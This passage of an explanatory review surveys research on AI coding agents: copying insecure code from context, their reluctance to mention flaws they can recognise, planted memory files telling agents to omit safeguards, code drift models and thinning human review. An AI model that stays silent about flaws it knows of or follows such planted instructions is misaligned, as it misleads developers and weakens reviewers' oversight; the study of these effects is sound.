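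Yu and colleagues tested the same mechanism by choosing what their models could read. On 74 tasks, they added one insecure example from the project to a context that already contained the right safeguard. The share of programs that worked but were open to attack rose by 6.3 percentage points. Irrelevant code of the same length, in the same position, raised it by only 0.6 points, so the cause was the example's content. The effect is smaller than in the ETH study partly because the safeguard remained in the context.

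Good examples in the context also helped. In libjpeg-turbo, an image library, the GIF reader once failed to reject images with a width of zero, which led to a division by zero. GPT-5.4 repeated the error in every run with four contexts that had no check for zero width. When the context included the check from another image reader in the same library, the model reproduced the check every time.

Agents seem to copy particular patterns rather than become generally careless in a messy project. Sun and colleagues found only small changes, which differed from agent to agent, when the neighboring code had kinds of weaknesses that couldn't occur in the new application.

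### Asking for local style or for caution

Sun and colleagues also added one-sentence instructions to the C and C++ tasks.

| Added instruction | Gap, lowest to highest agent |
|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 points |
| Follow the project's structure and code style | 39 to 55 points |
| Be careful with existing code, or follow security best practices | 11 to 32 points |

Telling agents to follow the local style, which is normally good advice, made them copy more of both the secure and insecure patterns around them. In the backend tasks, this instruction raised GLM 5.3's loss from insecure neighboring code from 4.5 to 9.0 points, and it also increased the benefit of secure neighboring code.

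Warning agents to be careful with existing code had mixed results in the backend tasks. It returned Opus 5 to its level without neighboring code, helped GLM 5.3 somewhat and made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents also gained less from secure neighboring code with the warning than with the style instruction. The warning apparently made them rely less on existing code, whether it was good or bad.

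The general reminder about security improved results in both C and C++ contexts. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in every attempt in the secure context. In the insecure context, where the neighboring code lacked the safeguard, its success rate rose from 42.0% to 68.0%, but about a third of its attempts still failed.

Reminders may do less for other models. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents, all running on Qwen3.6. A one-line reminder lowered the share of programs that worked but were insecure only from 27.5% to 25.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Published security principles did little better. The share fell to 16.7% when the researchers restated the relevant principle for the kind of code involved, specifying where it applied and what had to be true there.

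### What agents say about their own flaws

Sun and colleagues then asked each of three agents two questions about the flawed code it had written in the insecure C and C++ contexts. They asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation so that one answer couldn't influence the other.

| Agent | Identifies the flaw when asked about bugs | Says it followed similar code with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
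| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.2% | 75.0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 69.7% | 75.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.8% | 78.8% |
| Average | 69.9% | 76.5% |

The agents rarely mentioned the problem unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 warned about the flaw in the final message of 11.8% of its vulnerable attempts, Opus 5 did so in 5.9%, and the other three agents never did.

Sun and colleagues describe this as a misalignment between security knowledge and behavior. The finding suggests that the agents often had the skill to recognize the flaw, although finding a bug after a direct question is easier than thinking of it while writing code. The researchers asked only about flawed code, so their results don't show how often the same question would produce a false alarm about secure code, which a developer relying on such reviews would need to know. The samples were also small, with at most 60 attempts per agent.

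Reviews of other people's code give similar results. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed eight models 265 real code changes, nearly all of which had introduced a vulnerability. The models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but explained it wrongly.

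The 76.5% figure is weaker evidence about cause than it may appear. When an agent explains its choice, it can read back through the conversation and see that it opened a similar file. Its explanation can correctly describe what it read and what the new code resembles, but it can't show that the agent would have included the check without opening that file, because an agent that would have omitted the check anyway could give the same explanation.

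The comparison between contexts is better evidence because only the neighboring code changed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 58% of attempts in the insecure context and 9% in the secure one. If secure examples never cause failures, about 49 of every 58 failures in the insecure context would not have happened with secure neighboring code. The comparison can't identify which 49, but an explanation can suggest which file to change in a follow-up test.

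Another experiment shows that an agent's account of its work can differ from the code it writes. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) planted instruction files that told agents to leave out defensive checks. In one run, the model DeepSeek called the file adversarial and decided to ignore it, but still wrote insecure code. Its code for the same task had been secure without the file, but with only one run per task, the difference could be chance. Overall, the files had no consistent effect, and whether an agent flagged a file as suspicious did not show whether the file had influenced its code.

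### An illustration of drift

Once someone merges a copied flaw, it becomes another example for the next agent. A simplified calculation shows where this could lead. Let s be the share of a project's security-sensitive functions that are secure, and suppose that each new function is secure with probability

p = 0.40 + 0.354s

The 0.354 is the average gap in the C and C++ tasks. The 0.40 is an assumption, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 42% in the insecure context.

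Suppose a project starts with 1,000 of these functions, 900 of them secure. New functions are then secure with probability 0.40 + 0.354 × 0.90 = 0.72. After 100 additions, about 972 of 1,100 functions are secure, so s has fallen from 0.90 to 0.88. It keeps falling as long as new code is less secure than the code already there, and levels off where the two are equal:

s = 0.40 + 0.354s

s = 0.40 / 0.646 = 0.62

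The drift is slow. If the project has grown to r times its original size, the secure share is approximately

s = 0.62 + 0.28 × r^(−0.646)

This gives 0.80 when the project has doubled in size and 0.68 when it is ten times its original size. A project that starts at 0.30 also moves toward 0.62, but from below, so the agent improves it.

Copying causes only part of this decline. If existing code had no influence and new functions were always secure with probability 0.72, the secure share would still fall from 0.90 to 0.72. Copying accounts for the remaining 10 points. With the backend gap of 7.8 points instead, and the same initial probability, the secure share would level off at 0.70.

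If the team fixes k old insecure functions for every new function it adds, the share levels off at (0.40 + k) / 0.646.

| Old functions repaired per 100 new ones | Long-run secure share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.77 |
| 18 | 0.90 |
| 24 | 0.99 |

Repairing 10 insecure functions for every 100 added raises the long-run share of secure functions by about 15 percentage points. The repairs themselves account for 10 of those points, and the rest comes from later functions having better examples to follow. This extra gain depends on agents seeing the repaired code, because they seem to learn little from making the repair. In 14 sequences of tasks, Guo and colleagues showed agents a failing security test, and the agents fixed the flaw 85.7% of the time. In a new session, the agents introduced the same type of flaw in 26.7% of later attempts, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never fixed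 one.

The calculation assumes that the probability rises linearly with s, that agents draw on the whole project equally, and that nobody catches a flaw before the merge. It also assumes that the agent never improves and that nobody deletes old code. Its main number comes from 20 places that had all contained a serious flaw before, so 0.62 is not a forecast for any real project. The ETH experiments cover only one step of the process, but they show that when agents had to follow the local style, increasing the number of neighboring applications from one to five strengthened both the good and the bad effects, as a feedback loop would require.

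### Do repeated edits make code less secure?

Several experiments have followed code through many revisions by a model. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025), an early one, began with ten short C and Java programs that had passed a security review. GPT-4o revised each program ten times under each of four kinds of request, producing 400 versions. In one case, the model removed a bounds check in the first round when asked to make the program faster.

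The researchers report that critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds. The original programs had none, so the comparison must be with some later version. The average counts are clearer, rising from 2.1 vulnerabilities per program in the first rounds to 6.2 in rounds eight to ten. Requests for new features led to 158 vulnerabilities in all, compared with 38 for requests to improve security.

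In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) ran 96 series of ten revisions, also with GPT-4o. By the end, 43.7% of the programs had more vulnerabilities than at the start. Even when GPT-4o was explicitly told to strengthen security, 28.6% did. Some revisions weakened security by deleting safeguards. Static analysis can miss these deletions because its rules detect known bad patterns, and a missing check may not match any.

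Security can also improve over repeated edits if the model receives specific feedback about security problems. In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) studied up to five rounds of repair on configuration files for cloud servers. After each round, the model received a scanner's warnings about the remaining problems. The share of security checks that passed rose from 73% to about 83%.

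Repairs broke a previously passing check in 13.8% of cases by a loose count and 3.3% by a strict one. If one of two encrypted storage areas lost its encryption, only the loose count includes it, so the strict count misses some real harm. Over a third of the losses in the loose count disappeared in later rounds. *Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026) adds that repeated repair works best when the report names a specific location and the edit stays small. Vague reports led to wider edits, with side effects that later rounds had to undo.

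These results don't show how fast security would worsen in a real project. The GPT-4o experiments used an old model on short programs, and no person reviewed the code between rounds. Editing does seem riskier than starting fresh. Rawal, Chiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* that models wrote more insecure code when they produced changes than when they wrote whole programs. But *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) reports that when agents' pull requests restructured Python code, 4.71% of files gained security warnings and 3.52% lost them, a small net decline in security per round of edits.

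## What happens to agent-written code after it is merged?

Experiments can show that an agent copies an unsafe pattern or lets a function grow, but not whether a project's maintainers later clean up the code. To find out, researchers identify changes that agents wrote in public repositories and check what remains of them months later.

### Finding an agent's code and following it

Coding agents often leave traces in the commits they write. Claude Code can name Claude as co-author in the commit message, and GitHub's Copilot agent commits from its own account. Robbes (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, used such traces to estimate that 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents. But a developer can paste in an agent's code without leaving a trace, so studies label some AI code as human. This tends to make AI and human code look more alike than they are.

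The agent label is also imperfect. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) inspected 325 merged pull requests that a public dataset attributes to agents. The agent had made all the substantive changes in 67% of them, a person had made them all in 6%, and both had made some in 22%. The rest were unclear.

The largest study to follow individual faults is *Debt Behind the AI Boom* by Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026). It covers 302,579 commits signed by Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin in 6,299 repositories, each with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks). The researchers ran static analysis on the changed files before and after each commit. They counted a warning as introduced only if it was new and on a line the commit had changed, so that an agent that added 15 lines at the top of a file wasn't blamed for every old warning further down. They then searched the newest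 version of the project for the same warning in similar surrounding code, following renamed files.

In a test script for librealsense, a library for depth cameras, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant, so the script crashed at that line. A maintainer added the definition three weeks later. In Firecrawl, a tool for collecting web pages, Devin passed a variable that didn't exist, and the error wasn't fixed for 42 days.

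### What 302,579 commits left behind

Liu and colleagues found that the code they studied had introduced 484,366 issues. Most were code smells, which are signs that code will be hard to maintain, such as an unused variable or an error handler that silently ignores every error.

| Type of issue | Introduced | Share | Compared with issues the same commits fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 432,748 | 89.3% | Slightly fewer (439,817 fixed) |
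| Correctness issues | 28,931 | 6.0% | More introduced than fixed |
| Security issues | 22,687 | 4.7% | About 1.5 times as many introduced as fixed |

The headline total leaves out repairs, which the last column takes into account. Agents' commits removed about 7,000 more code smells than they added, so by this measure they left the code very slightly cleaner. The balance was worse for correctness and security, where a single fault can do more harm. However, many of the security warnings concern risky coding practices that nobody could yet exploit.

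All the issues came from 27,677 commits, or 9.1% of the total, which averaged 17.5 issues each. According to the abstract, this share is above 15% for every assistant, but in the study's results it ranges from 7.5% for Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini.

Of the 464,900 issues from agents' commits that the researchers could track, 105,364 (22.7%) were still in the newest version of the project. Liu and colleagues did not compare agents' commits with human ones because they saw no reliable way to find commits written without AI, so their study does not show that people would have left fewer issues. Static analysis also misses most design problems, such as the booking service's conflicting permission checks.

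### Why "still there" doesn't mean permanent

More than half of the tracked issues were less than three months old when the researchers counted them. An issue that was still unfixed when the study ended might be fixed the next day or remain for ten years. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored.

Suppose the booking service has had ten issues. Eight appeared at least 90 days ago, and the developer fixed four of those within a month and left the rest. The other two appeared last week. Six of the ten, or 60%, therefore remain today. But only eight appeared long enough ago to show whether they last a month, and half of those did. The 60% figure is too high as an estimate of how many issues last a month because it treats the two new ones as if they already had. Survival analysis, a set of methods from medical statistics, avoids this mistake by counting each issue only for the time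 that somebody could observe it.

Liu and colleagues instead give the share still present by age.

| Time since introduction | Issues tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| More than 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

The share doesn't fall with each row, as it would if the groups differed only in age, so they must differ in other ways, perhaps in the projects or the size of the commits. The last row is the most informative about lasting damage, because more than a fifth of its issues had survived for over nine months. The rest had disappeared, but not necessarily because somebody repaired them, since the study counts every issue in a deleted file as resolved.

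Two of the researchers checked 99 issues by hand and found that the automatic survival label was right in 84.8% of cases. Their error rates imply that 48 of the 99 issues were still present, about twice the overall share. They don't discuss this difference. It may be because commits with the most issues count most in the overall figure, and all the issues from one huge commit can disappear at once.

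The number of surviving issues passed 100,000 by February 2026, which the researchers interpret as a growing burden. But the number of AI commits also grew quickly over that period, so the cumulative count would have risen even if the average commit had contained fewer issues.

### Agent code and human code in the same projects

A common worry is that developers merge agent-written code quickly and soon replace it. An early source of this worry was GitClear, a company that sells software for measuring code. It examined about 153 million changed lines and reported that as AI assistants spread, a growing share of lines was reverted or updated within two weeks. That trend covers everyone's code, so it can't show whether the AI-written lines were the ones being replaced.

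Rahman and colleagues followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 repositories. Within 14 days, later commits had changed 9.6% of the human lines, 12.0% of Devin's and 8.3% of those from the other agents, mainly Copilot and Codex. The researchers found no difference over those two weeks when they compared agent and human code within the same projects. By the end of 2025, later commits had changed 28.0% of agent lines and 34.5% of human lines.

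That advantage depends on how the researchers weight the data, as they show with an invented project. One of its 100 pull requests adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later. The other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody touches. As a result, 91% of the lines change, but they all come from 1% of the pull requests. When the researchers gave every pull request equal weight, agent lines were changed at a 17% lower rate than human lines (95% interval 7% to 25% lower). The difference was no longer significant when they gave every line equal weight.

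The reason for a change is more informative than its timing, because code that nobody changes may work well or may have defects that nobody has found. In a study of how long code goes unchanged, the booking service's invoice check would count as a success until someone noticed that suspended treasurers could get past it.

Xia and Miller classified the reasons code was changed or removed in 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026. Agent lines were changed or removed at about the same rate as human ones (11% higher, with an interval from 15% lower to 45% higher). But the rate of corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, was 49% higher for agent lines (interval 5% to 112%). The absolute difference was small. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. Agents' commits also introduced 14% more security warnings per line of source code than human commits,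 and 51% more of the most serious ones.

The same study has some evidence of accumulation. When the agent-written share of a project's code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was corrective were about 8% higher. The odds rose by about as much for commits by people, so the increase did not come only from agents correcting their own code. This is a correlation, and a fast-growing project may need more fixes whoever writes the code. The overall rate of changes to agent code varied greatly between projects, and was higher relative to human code in projects that merged more pull requests without review.

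Two other studies are less favorable to agents. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) found that human commits were more likely than those from any of five agents to keep all their added lines over the first three weeks, though the differences were small. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* summarizes work by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, who found that agents' pull requests had 1.62 times the odds of needing a verified fix within 30 days.

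Some of the disagreement comes from the methods. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* analyzed the 215 repositories in 88 ways. Code from the agents that developers supervise most closely, mainly Copilot, lasted longer than human code more often than chance would explain. In comparisons across projects, 15 of 22 analyses found that Devin's code was changed sooner when they treated every line as independent, but only three did after accounting for the fact that one commit often changes many lines of the same project. The paper also repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on its own data. It too found no significant difference in the overall rate of change, but whether agent code needed more corrections depended on the method for identifying bug fixes.

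The evidence therefore gives little support to the idea that agent code is disposable. The evidence that it needs more bug fixes is stronger but not conclusive.

### Comparing projects before and after adoption

Tracking individual lines or warnings doesn't show whether the project as a whole ends up worse than it would have been without agents, since nobody can observe the same project both with and without them. Difference-in-differences estimates how the project would have changed without agents by using the changes in similar projects that did not adopt them.

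Suppose a group of projects starts using an agent, and over the next six months their average number of static-analysis warnings rises from 100 to 156. In similar projects without the agent, the average rises 20%, from 80 to 96. At that rate, the first group would have reached 120 warnings without the agent. The agent's estimated effect is the other 36 warnings, an increase of 30% over the expected 120.

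The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed at the same rate if neither had adopted the agent. This assumption fails if a team adopts an agent because it is about to start a big rewrite. The method then counts warnings that the rewrite would have caused anyway as effects of the agent. Researchers can't test the assumption directly, but they can check whether the groups were already diverging before adoption.

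He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, applied this method to 806 repositories that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and 1,380 similar ones that had not. Most of the adopters began using it between August 2024 and March 2025. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, used nearly the same method to study agents that submit whole pull requests, which most of their projects adopted between April and July 2025. They separated 401 projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool from 117 that had already used an AI code editor. The table gives average effects after adoption, and "n.s." means not statistically significant.

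| Outcome | Cursor | Agent as first AI tool | Agent after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% (n.s.) | +36.3% | +3.1% (n.s.) |
| Lines added | +28.6% | +76.6% | −6.3% (n.s.) |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30.3% | +17.7% | +19.0% (n.s.) |
| Code complexity | +41.6% | +34.9% | +42.9% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% (n.s.) | +7.9% (n.s.) | −0.9% (n.s.) |

With Cursor, commits rose by 55% in the first month and 14% in the second, with no significant gain after that. The increases in warnings and complexity lasted through the six months for which the researchers report monthly effects. Projects whose first AI tool was an agent kept more of their gain in speed, and six months later they were still adding at least 49% more lines than expected, but their complexity also kept rising. In projects that had already used an AI editor, a small early gain in commits had become a loss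 by the sixth month.

In the last group, complexity was already significantly higher than in the comparison projects two months before the first agent pull request. The agents can't have caused that early difference, so the 42.9% is less reliable than the other estimates. He et al. found no such early difference in their data.

Messier code probably explains only part of why the gains in speed faded. He et al. used a second model to estimate how a project's complexity in one month affects the lines of code added in the next. Its main coefficient implies that doubling complexity reduces later output by about 39% (the paper's text gives 64.5%, which doesn't match the coefficient). The observed 42% increase in complexity would therefore reduce output by about 22%. Complexity would have to grow to about four times its original level to cancel the whole gain from Cursor, which the researchers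 consider unlikely. They suspect that many developers also tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped using it. The gain in speed persisted in months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings.

Most of the extra warnings came with the growth of the codebase, and Cursor had no significant effect on them once the same model accounted for size. Complexity was still about 9% higher than size and speed could explain. Maintainers have to deal with the full 42% increase, but the 9% is the better estimate of how Cursor changed the code itself rather than the amount of it.

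### Small projects and large ones

An average over hundreds of projects can hide opposite effects. *GenAI's Hidden Cost* (Niemeyer and Wessel, 2026) studied 1,091 Python repositories with an interrupted time series, which extends the trend from before an event and compares it with what followed. In small and medium projects, code debt began to grow faster. In large projects, code debt was stable and architectural debt fell faster than before, but design debt increased significantly.

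The result for large projects is a reason not to use a single score for technical debt, because a drop in one kind can hide a rise in another. It also fits the concern that agents keep individual lines tidy while the design gets worse, though the drop in architectural debt is evidence against this. Without a comparison group, such an analysis can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed at the same time. Large projects also tend to have more reviewers and stricter rules, and these, rather than size, may protect them.

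### Much more code, slightly more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied developers rather than projects, combining public GitHub records with Microsoft's usage data for more than 100,000 developers. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because people who seem not to use AI today may use it privately.

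Together, autocomplete, interactive agents and agents that work alone increased commits by 180%. Lines of code grew to about 17 times their earlier level, but the number of projects that a developer worked on rose by 50% and releases by only 30%. Four app marketplaces had more new apps, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not increase.

A gap like this is what slow harm would produce if developers spent much of the extra effort repairing earlier agent code. But Demirer and colleagues explain it by a bottleneck. Somebody still has to decide what to build, review the code and prepare a release, and AI has sped up those stages less. In their model, if the output of one stage grows by a factor A while the human work at the next stage stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by a factor of

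[θA⁻³ + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

Here θ measures how strongly the next stage depends on the earlier one. The exponents come from the researchers' estimate that AI output is a poor substitute for human effort (an elasticity of substitution of 0.25). If θ is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26%. The gap would therefore appear even if all the agents' code were excellent.

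The study's data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations because they measure quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads. Developers may also use agents for experiments they never meant to release, or put more into each release.

Data over time could help distinguish a fixed bottleneck from accumulating damage. A bottleneck would hold releases back by about the same amount each month, whereas accumulating damage should hold them back more and more, and eventually slow the coding too. The coding gains from interactive agents were 115% in the first ten weeks after adoption, 90% in the next ten and 109% in the ten after that. The gains did not fade, which is mildly reassuring, but the agents were also improving, and that could hide a growing burden from older code. Among early users of Claude Code, the gains rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model.

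## Why do human reviewers merge changes that do slow harm?

The developer of the booking service read change 40 before merging it. The second permission check was visible, but it gave correct answers and passed its tests, so the developer had no obvious reason to refuse the change.

### What a reviewer sees

A reviewer normally works from the author's description, the test results, and a diff, which shows the edited lines and a few unchanged lines around them. The reviewer can open the rest of the project, but has to know where to look.

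Duplication is hard to see in a diff because the original code is usually in a file that the change doesn't touch. The diff for change 40 contained the new invoice check but not the original permission check. The problem in change 171 was even harder to see. Its diff showed a correct edit to the original check, but the agent should also have edited two other files, which the diff left out because they hadn't changed.

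Drift over months is hard to see because a diff compares each version only with the one before. The booking function grew by about 14 lines per request. The reviewer of the thirtieth request saw about 14 reasonable lines added to a function that already had more than 400.

A diff doesn't show lost flexibility, because that depends on how hard future changes will be. In SlopCodeBench's code-search problem, for example, a reviewer at the second checkpoint would have had to guess that a simple loop over the text would be inadequate for the third.

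In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for duplication that a diff doesn't show. They compared each new function in 617 pull requests to crewAI, a framework for building AI agents, with every function already in the project. They used a model that gives similar scores to functions that do the same job in different words. Each pull request's redundancy score was the similarity of its closest match, and the average was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people. Reviewers didn't seem to mind, as comments on agents' work across 3,858 pull requests to Python projects expressed less anger and disgust than comments on people's work.

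Plausible-looking code may hide repetition from reviewers, as Huang and colleagues conclude, but their data don't show this. Their repetition score counts only the closest match, so a pull request that adds many functions tends to score higher than one that adds few. Reviewers may also have noticed the repetition but stayed polite, or seen no point in getting angry at a program.

### What careful reviewers catch

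Reviewers do notice some bad code that tests miss. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers of three well-known Python projects reviewed 296 patches that AI models had written for real issues. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of those. They didn't know whether a model or a person had written each patch.

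METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, treated that 68% as the highest score one could expect. Even after this adjustment, it estimated that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some of those patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's standards.

The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now old, and the models could not respond to the maintainers' comments. The study is still good evidence that people can judge quality from a small diff, since the human patches changed about 17 lines on average. But the maintainers judged each patch on its own and never had to decide whether to accept, say, the fortieth reasonable addition to the same function.

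The review conditions were also unusually good. The maintainers knew their projects, METR paid them by the hour with a bonus for reviews that their peers rated highly, and nobody was waiting for the merge. Ordinary reviewers may have too many changes to read, stop paying attention, know only part of the system, or gain more from speed than from care. All four explanations could be true at once, but some have much better evidence than others.

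### Too many changes to read

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Several of the researchers had also worked on the study of Cursor.

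Pull requests per active developer at the company rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The number of active developers also grew, so total pull requests rose to 3.1 times the earlier number, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The average reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and reviews became less thorough.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
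|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. This is what one would expect if reviewers have a fixed amount of attention and quickly approve the extra work. They don't seem to have been more lenient with AI code in particular. Changes labeled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month, and they received about 9% more comments.

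These review figures describe a trend at one company, with no comparison group. The company also chose to send more work to automated reviewers and to approve some changes automatically, so the fall in human review was partly a policy decision.

Volume may also explain why AI-written pull requests get less review in open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after an adjustment that kept the most prolific contributors from dominating the average. For people running fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. These people already got less review than others in early 2024, before such agents were in use, when their rate was only about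 50%.

In the GitHub data that Agarwal and colleagues followed, the share of merged agent changes without human review fell sharply as agents spread. But a recorded review doesn't always mean that someone evaluated the change independently. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found that people who took part in reviews of agents' pull requests were often giving the agent instructions instead.

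### Why reverts miss slow harm

He and colleagues found that the share of changes the company later reverted did not rise despite the thinner reviews, and even fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature. The researchers interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures don't capture maintainability.

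Teams usually revert a change when something breaks soon after the merge and they can trace the problem to that change. If change 120 had made the phone app crash, the developer would probably have reverted it the same afternoon.

By contrast, a suspended treasurer can't misuse the invoice check until 131 more changes have been merged after change 40. Reverting change 40 at that point would remove invoices from the service altogether, so the developer would add the missing rule instead, which counts as a bug fix. At the company's final rate of 44 pull requests a month, one developer would take about three months to make 131 changes, so a search for bug fixes in the two weeks after a merge would miss this one as well.

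The number of reverts can also grow while their share of all pull requests stays flat or falls. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times theirs. The company was therefore undoing more changes, even though reverts were a smaller share of the total.

### Loss of attention

Claude Code originally asked for permission before editing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic reports that users approved about 93% of these prompts and became less attentive to them over time, which it calls approval fatigue. The 93% figure covers actions during a session, not merges, and a user who lets the agent run a command can still reject the finished code.

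A high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness either. If 95 of every 100 requests are harmless, a user who reads them all and refuses only the harmful ones will approve 95%. To detect carelessness, researchers would need to know how often people approve requests they should refuse. Anthropic also found that experienced users let the agent act without asking about twice as often as new users but interrupted it more often. Some of them may have been watching the agent work instead of reviewing each request.

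*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests on GitHub. It compared the first tenth of each person's reviews with the last tenth. Approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of pull requests written by humans in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

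Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely cause, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. But reviewers would also approve more and comment less if they found fewer faults. Updates to the agents during the study may have improved their code, and the researchers had no direct measure of whether it improved. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found that approvals still rose with a reviewer's experience after accounting for the date and the size of the change, but it used the same dataset, so it isn't independent confirmation.

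In a study presented at ESEM, a conference on empirical software engineering, Awan (2026) attributes more permissive reviews to wider changes in software development, not to agents. The study compared 669 developers before and after they adopted agents, using 228 developers from projects without agent activity as controls. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups. The developers who adopted agents also wrote descriptions that were 76.8% longer and tested their code slightly more.

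Awan's result weakens the claim that working with agents makes people careless. It doesn't rule out AI as a cause of the wider change, because some of the controls may have used AI tools that left no trace. Whatever the cause, reviewers are more likely to merge changes that do slow harm when their reviews are thinner.

Reviewers seem to start out fairly cautious about AI-generated code. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labeled some passages as AI-generated. Reviewers spent longer looking at the labeled passages, up to 60% longer when the code was complex, but read them about as closely as the others.

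*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners. Of these, 64.9% said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones, and 61.1% wanted more evidence before approving the AI-written ones. But neither a questionnaire nor a one-hour session can show how carefully the same people would read an agent's two-hundredth change. Khojah and colleagues also didn't measure whether the reviewers found the faults in the code.

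### Missing knowledge of the whole system

Even an attentive reviewer with plenty of time could approve change 171 without knowing that two other permission checks exist. This explanation fits slow harm especially well because spending more time on the diff would not reveal those checks.

In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey distinguishes problems in a project's code from gaps in what its team understands and in what anyone has written down.

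| Kind of debt | Where the problem is | Example from the booking service |
|---|---|---|
| Technical debt | Code | Three separate permission checks |
| Cognitive debt | The team's shared understanding | The developer has forgotten that there are three |
| Intent debt | Recorded goals, limits and reasons | No document requires every part of the service to use the same check |

Storey describes a student team whose progress stopped in the eighth week of a course because simple changes kept breaking things elsewhere. The students first blamed messy code, but later found that nobody could explain how the parts were supposed to work together or why they had made certain design decisions, and they hadn't written down the reasons.

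Storey argues that AI may reduce technical debt while increasing the other two kinds. People who write code themselves, even messy code, learn something about how it works, but they can accept generated code without learning much. The kinds of debt can also make each other worse. If nobody recorded that there should be only one permission check, neither a new reviewer nor the agent has a way to learn the rule.

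In *Cognitive Tours*, Storey (2026) later described cognitive debt as a state in which nobody can confidently explain how a system works or predict the impact of a change. Predicting that impact is a large part of a reviewer's job. The model is useful for sorting the problems, but one student team's story doesn't show how common they are.

There is some controlled evidence that people understand generated code less well than code they write themselves. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), 35 students, academics and developers each wrote one short piece of Java code themselves and produced another with a chatbot. The researchers then planted small errors in both, such as a number that was off by one. On average, participants finished looking for errors 20% faster in their own code and found 11% more of them. Participants who relied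 heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task showed significantly worse understanding.

These tasks were tiny, and the participants had only just produced the code, so the experiment can't show how understanding changes over months in a large system. It is most relevant to developers who merge their own agents' work, because in the past they would have written that code themselves. They would then have had an author's understanding of it, which someone reviewing a colleague's code never had.

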